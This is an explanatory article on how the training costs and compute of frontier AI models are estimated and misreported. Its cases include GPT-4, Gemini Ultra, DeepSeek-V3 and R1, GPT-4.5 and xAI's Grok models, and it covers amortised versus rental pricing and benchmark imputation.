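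The paper's main finding, that the cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, is more reliable than any single cost estimate. Calculating costs from rental prices gives a similar factor, 2.5, because overstating every model's cost by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. However, leaving out models trained on Google's chips raises the growth factor for amortised costs to about 3 a year, so how those chips are treated affects the trend too. Epoch AI's web summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, also gives 2.4, but it uses up to 45 models instead of 41 and a 95% interval instead of a 90% one, so it probably describes an earlier version of the paper.

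### Why Gemini Ultra changes places with GPT-4

Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPU v4 chips. At rental prices the run cost $191 million, compared with GPT-4's $78 million. Its amortised cost was $30 million, compared with $40 million. Each model's two costs use the same chip-hours, so the reversal must come from the price of an hour:

| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia A100 | Google TPU v4 |
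| Chip-hours | 57 million | about 126 million |
| Rental cost | $78 million | $191 million |
| Rental cost per chip-hour | $1.37 | $1.52 |
| Amortised cost | $40 million | $30 million |
| Amortised cost per chip-hour | $0.70 | $0.24 |

GPT-4's chip-hours are the middle of the leaked range. Gemini Ultra's assume 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a utilisation of 40 per cent.

Renting an A100 would have cost a customer about as much as renting a TPU, which makes sense because their peak speeds are similar. But a company that buys an A100 pays Nvidia's profit margin, while Google gets its TPUs for roughly what they cost to develop and make. The rental price of a TPU also includes Google's margin, which Google doesn't pay when it uses its own chips. The rental cost is twice the amortised cost for GPT-4 and more than six times the amortised cost for Gemini Ultra.

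The cost estimate for Gemini Ultra depends on a guess at the price of its chips, because Google has never sold TPUs. Cottier and colleagues made two estimates for the TPU v4. The first, $2,203, was scaled from the cost of making Nvidia's H100. They consider it too low because it leaves out research costs and the effect of Google's smaller production volumes. The second, $12,119, was based on what Nvidia would have charged for a chip of the same performance, and they consider it too high. They used the geometric mean of the two, $5,176.

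Which model had the higher amortised cost depends on where the true chip price lies in that range. Including about $3 million for electricity, Gemini Ultra's amortised cost would be about $15 million at the lower chip price and about $65 million at the higher one. Above roughly $7,000 per chip, Gemini Ultra is the more expensive model by both definitions. If the errors in the two amortised costs are independent, the published intervals imply only about a 60 per cent chance that GPT-4's was higher. It is much safer to conclude that the rental price overstates Google's cost by more than it overstates OpenAI's.

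### The compute behind both costs

Gemini Ultra's chip-hours are also an estimate. Google disclosed that it had used TPU v4 chips in groups of 4,096, spread over several data centres, but not how many groups it used or for how long. Epoch AI estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP by combining benchmark imputation with calculations from hardware details, and labels the estimate "Low-precision". Stanford HAI published the same figure, writing that the model "required" 50 billion petaFLOP. It did not call this an estimate, although the same paragraph describes the much better documented figure for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as one.

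The hardware side of the calculation is easy to approximate. SemiAnalysis reportedly put the cluster at 14 groups, or 57,344 chips, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a training time of around 100 days. With the TPU v4's peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40 per cent:

57,344 × 2.75 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is a weak check, because Stanford took its training times from Epoch AI's data. Another press report put the cluster at 77,000 chips, which would raise the result to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. In 2023, SemiAnalysis also predicted that Google would use five times GPT-4's pre-training compute by the end of the year. If Gemini Ultra had matched that prediction, it would have taken about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

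Both of Gemini Ultra's costs rise in proportion to its compute. At 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, its amortised cost would be about $44 million, slightly more than GPT-4's, so the reversal depends on the compute estimate as well as the chip price.

### Which cost answers which question

Rental cost is the right figure for someone who has no chips and wants to know what a run would cost. It suits the argument Stanford HAI uses it for, that rising costs have shut universities out of building leading models. The prices are public, and using them avoids having to guess how fast chips lose value. There is also an economic case for applying rental cost to Google, because Google could not rent out its TPUs while they were training Gemini Ultra, and the lost rent is a real cost. That holds only if customers would have rented the chips at the advertised price, which is doubtful for more than 50,000 at once.

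Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised cost for leading models because it comes closer to what a developer gives up by training one. It is the figure to compare with the revenue a model brings in. However, it covers only the hours a run uses, so if a cluster stands idle between runs, the developer still bears the loss in value but no model's cost includes it.

For GPT-4, the purchase price of the hardware, which measures the capital a newcomer needs, was about twenty times the amortised cost. The full development cost, including staff, best measures what it takes to produce such a model from scratch, but Cottier and colleagues advise against using it as the default until there is better evidence on experiments and staffing.

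### How the AI Index figures spread

Stanford HAI states in the research chapter of its 2024 report that the costs are based on cloud rental prices, and in the chapter's appendix that developers who bought their hardware may have paid a different amount. The list of top takeaways at the front, which most journalists probably read first, gives compute costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra without mentioning either point.

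Stanford HAI's own news article on the report called the $191 million Gemini's "price tag". Lazzaro's Fortune article, *U.S. tech companies dominate the generative AI boom* (2024), kept the word "estimated" and specified that the money was for compute, but did not mention the rental prices behind the estimate. It also noted that $78 million was lower than some earlier estimates for GPT-4. Tech Brew (2024) turned the point estimate for Gemini Ultra into a minimum, "upward of $191 million". *AI Trends in Depth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, stated that Gemini Ultra "cost $191.4 million to train", although the same paragraph described GPT-3's cost as an estimate. The chart site Voronoi explained that the figures came from cloud rental prices. Stanford HAI had not published an interval, so none of these writers could have copied one from the report.

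Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index changed its estimates to $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Gemini Ultra. It also added newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million and xAI's Grok-2 at $107 million. Stanford HAI again used rental prices and gave no uncertainty intervals. A footnote refers readers to the paper by Cottier and colleagues for details of the method, but that paper's preferred figures are $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra.

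The $41 million figure for Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, may be derived from another cost figure. Epoch AI had no hardware details for the model, so it estimated the compute by dividing a reported training cost by a cloud company's rental rate. If the $41 million was calculated from that compute, it is only the reported cost converted into FLOP and back at a different price.

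Tom's Hardware treated the 2025 figures as money that companies had spent. It reported that companies spent an average of 28 times as much on their latest flagship model as on the one before, and that Meta had the largest increase, from $3 million to $170 million. Meta runs its own data centres, so neither amount is what it paid. The rental method probably overstates both amounts, so their ratio is more reliable than the amounts themselves.

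Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has no section on training costs in its research chapter, unlike the two previous editions. This is probably because, as the chapter notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training duration for several of their largest models. Training duration is needed to calculate chip-hours, and from them the cost of renting the chips. The economy chapter discusses what whole companies spend on compute.

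Other sources continue to estimate costs for single models, mostly by the amortised method. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date, using Epoch AI data up to July 2026. According to the caption, the costs are amortised and carry substantial uncertainty. By that measure, the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, or about $400 million if GPT-4's cost $40 million.

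## The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3

The published costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are outsiders' estimates. For DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, the developer published a cost itself, along with the chip-hours behind it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the total down by stage of training:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
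|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to sell in China under American export rules. DeepSeek disclosed the chip-hours but assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In the same paragraph as the total, it wrote that the costs cover only the official training and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to find out what it contributes.) The $5.576 million is therefore an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run.

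DeepSeek did make the figure fairly easy to misread by calling the 2.788 million hours the model's "full training", a phrase the report's abstract repeats without the exclusion. The total probably also excludes the training of a second model, though DeepSeek did not say so. During post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from this model, which belonged to its R1 series and was still unreleased. The 5,000 hours counted for post-training can hardly include training it, since DeepSeek later reported 101,000 hours for one stage of R1 alone.

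### Whether the chip-hours are plausible

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The H800's peak speed in a 16-bit number format is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the pre-training hours imply this utilisation:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2,664,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 0.35

That utilisation is within the usual range of 30 to 50 per cent. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip has a higher peak speed, and utilisation is lower when measured against that peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumed an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and got 23 per cent. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, and described the run as, if anything, surprisingly expensive.

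Training V3 required heavy traffic between chips because the model sends each token to eight specialised experts, most of them on other chips. Epoch AI roughly calculated that delivering the tokens over the cluster's main network would take 11 days on its own. Returning the results and repeating the exchange for the backward pass could push the total past the 55 days that pre-training lasted. DeepSeek avoided this delay by computing while data was in transit and by keeping more of the traffic on the faster links inside each server.

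Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) give a second set of figures from inside the company in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. They report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the technical report's figure for pre-training. They put utilisation at 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak, rather than 35 per cent, because they count about 250 billion FLOP per token. The rule of six gives 222 billion and omits the arithmetic V3 uses to relate the tokens of a text to one another.

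All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement is better evidence that they are consistent than that they are true, as with the GPT-4 leak. But the evidence is better than it was for GPT-4, because named engineers published the numbers and anyone can download the model and check its size. Epoch AI checked the size from the published configuration file, which puts about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters in the specialised experts. Outsiders can't check how many tokens the model was trained on.

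Even large errors would leave the cost within the same order of magnitude. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also counts operations by the rule of six, gives a utilisation of 21 per cent for steady pre-training on newer Nvidia chips, or 18 per cent including restarts. If DeepSeek's utilisation had been that low, V3's pre-training would have cost $9 million to $10 million at $2 an hour. At the reported efficiency, pre-training would have cost ten times the reported amount only if DeepSeek had used 148 trillion tokens. It reported using 33 trillion for its much later V4 model.

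The price is less certain than the GPU hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* calls the $5.6 million imprecise because DeepSeek did not rent the servers. That is fair, but the final run probably cost less than $5.6 million, since rental prices tend to overstate the cost to a developer that owns its chips.

### How the figure came to cover more

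On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to work through problems step by step. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 at the time, so people used V3's. By 31 January, *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was discussing $5.5 million as the cost of R1. *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on long-form writing with language models, includes a sample report that gives R1 "estimated training costs" of $5.58 million and compares them with more than $100 million for GPT-4.

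Reporting V3's training cost as R1's was a mistake, but the error was small. DeepSeek later said the additional training for R1 cost $294,000, which brings the total for both stages to $5.87 million, about 5 per cent more than V3 alone.

Comparisons with other models introduced more serious errors. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) correctly assigns the $5.6 million to V3 but describes it as a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which would put those at $280 million each. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5 million to $6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o, but the $100 million looks like Sam Altman's minimum for the original GPT-4, an earlier model. Published estimates of GPT-4's cost at rental prices range from $63 million to $79 million, or 11 to 14 times V3's cost.

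The largest mismatch was between the cost of one training run and the entire spending of American AI companies. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of one of those companies, Anthropic, denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million "what cost US AI companies billions". The billions pay for chips, staff, research and serving customers, as well as for every model a company trains. DeepSeek had explicitly left most of these out of its total.

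At least one later source made the opposite mistake and treated the disclosure as an outsider's guess. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI research tools, describes a model checking the claim that V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours and about $5.6 million. The model correctly identified the hours as a thousand times too high, but it also called the dollar figure a "community-derived estimate" that was not in the technical report. The figure is in the report's introduction, yet the paper's final judgement upheld the model's verdict.

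### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* puts the loss at $600 billion for Nvidia and roughly $1 trillion for the whole stock market. The usual explanation is that investors thought AI companies would need far fewer chips if they could train a leading model for $6 million.

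The cost figure may well have affected the share price, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek had published it a month earlier. Other news about R1 may have mattered too. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Amodei suspects that R1 drew attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 hid. He also points out that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. Nobody has worked out how much each of these affected the share price.

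Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" because, he argued, companies spend any savings on training better models. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's models were already increasing demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's shares rose by over 4 per cent on the day DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, according to the newsletter essay *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently no longer treated every strong DeepSeek model as bad news for Nvidia.

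### What the replies measured

The first objections were about what the figure covered. On 28 January, PYMNTS reported that Bank of America had called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, as the site's article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* recounts. DeepSeek had acknowledged this omission, so the criticism applies better to the people who repeated the number without mentioning it.

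Patel and colleagues published their estimate on 31 January. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. They estimated the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They referred readers to SemiAnalysis's own market model for the chip counts.

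Amodei's reply included a cost for one of Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he wrote, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model. The figures in the dispute cover very different things:

| Figure | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Chip time for V3's final training run, at a rental price | Disclosed hours, assumed price |
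| "a few $10M's" | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no cost method given | Disclosed loosely by an executive |
| Over $500 million | DeepSeek's investment in GPUs | Estimated by Patel and colleagues |
| About $1.6 billion | DeepSeek's servers | Estimated by Patel and colleagues |
| $944 million | Operating those servers | Estimated by Patel and colleagues |

Only Amodei's remark is roughly comparable to DeepSeek's figure, because both concern the cost of training one model. If "a few" means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much as V3. Amodei argued that this fit the normal trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be behind the American models by a factor of about two, so a model costing an eighth as much would be unremarkable. This conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess.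 A 2020 paper by his team had put the gain from better algorithms at only 1.68-fold a year, although that excluded better hardware and he thought progress had sped up since. He also had an interest in the matter, since he ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls on China.

Patel and colleagues instead estimated what DeepSeek had spent as a company. They called the $6 million figure "wrong" as a training cost, but then said it was the chip cost of the pre-training run, which is nearly what DeepSeek had claimed. They also listed the cost of owning hardware among the figure's omissions. That is doubtful, because a market rental price normally covers the owner's hardware, electricity and building.

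Both sets of numbers can be right, because 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours in a year and V3's final training run used 0.6 per cent of that. The rest of the fleet's time went to research, serving users and High-Flyer's trading, and some of the chips may have arrived after the run.

The size of DeepSeek's fleet is much less certain than the size of the training run. Reuters reported that American officials believed DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the export controls began, while Nvidia told Reuters that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Amodei also cited the 50,000 chips, and valued them at around $1 billion, but he took the count from press reports of SemiAnalysis's work and warned that it might not be true, so his estimate doesn't corroborate SemiAnalysis's. He guessed from that count that DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the major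 American AI companies. Comparing companies thus gives a factor of two or three and comparing models gives a factor of four to nine, while the ratios in the hundreds come from comparing a model with a company.

Several outlets made the same comparison in reverse, to argue that DeepSeek had lied. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gave the cost as "$1.3 bn, not $6 mn", a lower server figure than the $1.6 billion now in the SemiAnalysis article. Zuhair, in *AI Markets Were Deceived To Believe In DeepSeek's Low Training Costs*, put the true costs at "400 times higher". The 400 probably came from adding $944 million to $1.3 billion and dividing by $5.576 million, which gives 402. TweakTown reported that DeepSeek had spent billions on training R1. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* was more careful, describing the $1.6 billion as investment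 in servers that DeepSeek also used for research and financial modelling.

A fair figure for developing V3 would lie between the two extremes. Cottier and colleagues estimate, from a few Western models, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. That would put V3 at roughly $7 million to $22 million before staff pay, though DeepSeek may have experimented more than the developers of those models did. Patel and colleagues report that one of V3's main innovations, a way of using less memory when handling long texts, took a team several months to develop.

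### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek published a cost for R1 in September 2025, when a revised version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) again assumes $2 per H800-hour. DeepSeek first used 101,000 H800-hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned by attempting problems and receiving rewards for good answers. It then used 5,000 hours to create training examples and 41,000 to train R1 itself. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000.

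The $294,000 figure is the cost of turning V3 into R1. It excludes the cost of training V3 and of the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model using older A100 chips. Calling it the cost of R1 understates the combined cost of training V3 and turning it into R1 by a factor of 20.

In January, Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek withheld R1's compute figure because disclosing it would show that the company had more chips than it had publicly suggested. The paper reports 512 chips for R1, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. That doesn't support their suspicion, though the paper's table covers only the successful runs.

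Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for the same added training, more than three times too high. It had assumed 65,536 sample answers per training step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and named this as its largest uncertainty. The revised paper gives 512 for a smaller model trained in a similar way. If DeepSeek also used 512 for R1-Zero, Epoch AI's assumption was 128 times too high. In that case, the chips worked far less efficiently than Epoch AI had assumed, which offset most of the error in its cost estimate.

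Most news coverage left V3 out. A Reuters article on CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, compared the $294,000 with Altman's statement that training OpenAI's foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but did not mention V3's $5.576 million. It also reported that R1 had trained for "a total of 80 hours" on 512 chips, but those hours covered only the last stage, which would have cost $82,000.

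Another site reprinted the article as *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), as though the new number had replaced the old one. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* called the new number "once again significantly lower than previous estimates". Reuters had correctly described it as DeepSeek's first estimate of R1's training costs. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek spent $294,000 to train its popular AI model* (2025) dropped the reference to R1 and reported that DeepSeek had never before given a figure for its training costs.

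Some articles also miscopied the numbers. The paper gives the chip count as "64*8", meaning 512, which HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train* turned into 648. The headline of *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover* puts R1's cost at "$2 Million", evidently because someone read 2.08 million Chinese yuan as dollars. The article repeats the $2 million but also gives the correct amounts in both currencies. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the underlying model.

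### The same dispute over later models

In November 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, and CNBC reported that it had cost $4.6 million to train. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the report, including its attribution to a single unnamed source. Within a week, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered questions about the figure on Reddit. He said that it "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments were a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

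Yang did not call the number wrong or offer a better one, so it remains a leak, and it is unclear whether it covers all the model's training or only the stage that added reasoning. People still compared it with DeepSeek's disclosure. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* credited the cost to CNBC without mentioning the anonymous source, and noted that it was $1 million below the figure for V3. A United Nations University page used the $4.6 million to argue that the leading companies' advantage in compute was "evaporating".

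For V4, DeepSeek seems to have changed its practice. The introduction and pre-training sections of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give the model's size and training data but, unlike the V3 report, no chip-hours or cost. AI Newspaper Today's *DeepSeek V4* nevertheless reported that training had cost about $5.2 million, without naming a source. The disclosed numbers make this doubtful. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

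6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is three times V3's compute. At V3's efficiency and price, pre-training would have cost about $16 million. Newer chips or better software could have lowered this, but for the total to be $5.2 million, DeepSeek would have had to get three times as much computation per dollar as it did with V3. The same article says V4 generates images and video, whereas ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes it as purely a language model, which is another reason to distrust the article.

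ChinaTalk also relays insiders' accounts of a serious training failure at DeepSeek in mid-2025, when the company was adapting to different chips. A cost for V4 calculated the same way as V3's $5.576 million would leave out whatever DeepSeek spent on the failed training.

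## Compute estimates for models whose developers disclose little

DeepSeek published the chip-hours behind V3 but seems to have left them out for V4, and most large developers disclose less than that. To measure the trend, Luccioni and colleagues sorted the 754 models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025 that Epoch AI classes as notable into three categories. A model counted as "direct disclosure" if its developer had reported energy use or emissions, and as "indirect disclosure" if the developer had published either training-compute data or the model's weights (its trained parameters), which let outsiders attempt an estimate. All other models counted as "no disclosure".

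From 2010 to 2018 no developer disclosed anything directly, and only 17 per cent of models came with data for an indirect estimate. Openness improved from 2019, and direct disclosure peaked at 10 per cent in 2022. It then fell sharply as companies turned their models into products, and by early 2025 most new notable models again came with no disclosure. Such models had an even larger share of use. In May 2025 they processed 84 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 2 per cent for models with direct disclosure.

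These shares probably overstate how much developers disclose about compute. A developer who releases a model's weights reveals its size but may not reveal how many tokens it was trained on, and estimators need both numbers to estimate compute by multiplying parameters by tokens. For many leading models, estimators have had to work from test scores, executives' remarks and whatever they can learn about data centres.

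### Inferring compute from test scores

When Epoch AI knows neither a model's size nor its training hardware, it falls back on benchmark imputation. This method estimates compute by comparing the model's scores on tests such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) with S-shaped curves fitted to models whose compute is known. Because developers learn to get higher scores from the same compute, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If it has any information about the developer's hardware, it combines that with the benchmark-based estimate.

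To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest and estimated the missing ones:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
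| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses no information about the training run, but the average is based on seven estimates, two of which are for the same model.

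Five of the seven estimates are too high. The worst is for DeepSeek-V2, probably because the method infers compute from scores, and DeepSeek got unusually good scores from little compute. The method should also overestimate compute for any other developer whose models are more efficient than the comparison models. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. The model came out later than the others, so its scores would have led to an overestimate.

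For the largest models, the error may well go the other way. No model in the test used more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so any estimate above that is an extrapolation. An S-shaped curve flattens towards the top, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. If a developer uses ten times as much compute on a model and gains only a few points, the estimate will miss most of the increase.

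Benchmark imputation does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so their scores depend on the computation they use to answer as well as on their training. Applying a curve fitted to models that answer straight away would attribute all of the improvement to training. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It judges only that they probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, since each is likely built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro and the companies had enough chips. Most leading models now reason in this way, so benchmark imputation is useful mainly for models from 2023 and 2024.

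Imputed figures also cause problems when people use them to test whether more compute still improves scores. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to Meta's eight Llama 3 models and extrapolated it to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The post said "we know" that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found the model on or above the trend. That is a real test if the tenfold figure is right. If the figure had been imputed from GPT-4.5's own scores, the model would have landed near the trend however good or bad it was. Epoch AI records the estimation method in a separate field of its database so that researchers can filter out imputed figures.

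### GPT-4.5

OpenAI had not published the tenfold figure. Its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called the model the company's largest yet and said it had trained on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, but gave neither its size nor its training compute. According to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), the company declined to provide either. The best support for "ten times" comes from Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, whom Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes as saying that the company had to spread the training over several clusters, "aiming for another 10x jump". That describes a goal, and "10x" may not refer to the number of operations. If OpenAI did reach ten times the compute of GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 implies 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, and the error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over.

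In its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently by imputing it from benchmark scores. That is only three times its estimate for GPT-4.

For a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated the hardware instead, explaining that it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP. From satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate, it put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It put the duration at 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Multiplying by the H100's 16-bit peak speed and a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent gives these extremes:

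40,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 165 × 86,400 ≈ 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP

This range is too wide. Epoch AI's limits are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so it gives a 10 per cent chance that the cluster had fewer than 40,000 chips and a 10 per cent chance that the run was shorter than 90 days. If utilisation also has a 10 per cent chance of being below 30 per cent, and the three are independent, the chance of all three being that low is one in a thousand. Combining the errors by the sum of squares gives a central value of 2.6 × 10^26 and an 80 per cent range, like those of the inputs, of 1.4 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26.

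Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is below even the low end of the range. Training on about 63,000 chips for 122 days, the middle of each range, would use that little compute only if utilisation were under 10 per cent. The imputed figure was almost certainly too low, as expected from a flattening curve.

Epoch AI seems to have reached the same conclusion. *Power & grid demand*, an undated dashboard that displays Epoch's data, lists GPT-4.5 at 10^26.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^26. The dashboard includes GPT-5, which the older list does not, so its data must be more recent. The revision raised the estimate about sixfold, although OpenAI is not known to have disclosed anything new about the model in the meantime. The new figure is within the hardware range, near the top.

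Readers have no easy way to learn of such a change. Epoch AI's changelog covers its documentation and table layout, but has no entry for revised estimates of individual models. Someone who cites Epoch AI for GPT-4.5 can therefore report, in good faith, either 3 or 19 times GPT-4's compute. Mixing the old and new estimates in one comparison is worse. The dashboard lists GPT-5 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 6.3 × 10^25, which is almost exactly the old figure for GPT-4.5. A chart that used both figures would show the two models with about the same compute, although Epoch AI's current figures put GPT-5's compute at about a sixth of GPT-4.5's.

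### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, doesn't publish training compute in technical papers, but it talks about its hardware, and outsiders can see much of it. Epoch AI used the training time, the chips available and statements by xAI and Musk to estimate training compute at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 2 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3. It labelled both estimates "High-precision".

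The dashboard's later figure for Grok 3 is 10^26.5, or about 3.2 × 10^26, roughly a third lower than Epoch AI's old figure. The change plausibly comes from two different comparisons that forum users noted in xAI's announcements. Musk said that Grok 3 had 15 times the compute of Grok 2, and a member of the team said 10 times. Multiplying Grok 2's 3.0 × 10^25 by 15 gives 4.5 × 10^26, close to the old figure, and multiplying by 10 gives 3.0 × 10^26, close to the new one. Musk had also said that Grok 2 used fewer than 8,000 chips, so the 15 may have been a ratio of chips.

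The schedule supports the lower number. xAI had its first 100,000 H100s running in Memphis in early September 2024 and finished pre-training Grok 3 by January 2025. Three months at a utilisation of 40 per cent gives:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This check uses the company's own chip count, but outsiders could watch the building being constructed, which was not possible for GPT-4.

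Grok 4 followed in July 2025. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still names it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run at a company that discloses nothing could have been larger. In its analysis of the resources used for Grok 4, Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates of FLOP and chip-hours rely largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". It then calculated the energy, water, emissions and cost from the estimated chip-hours. If that estimate is double the true figure, all four results are doubled too, so their consistency with each other isn't evidence that any of them is right.

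These derived estimates have spread further than the warning. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* states the cost as fact in its headline, which adds that the training used as much energy as a city of 4,000 people. The article's opening sentence does credit Epoch AI's estimates. In a later introduction to AI for general readers, Epoch AI itself wrote without qualification that the training "consumed" as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

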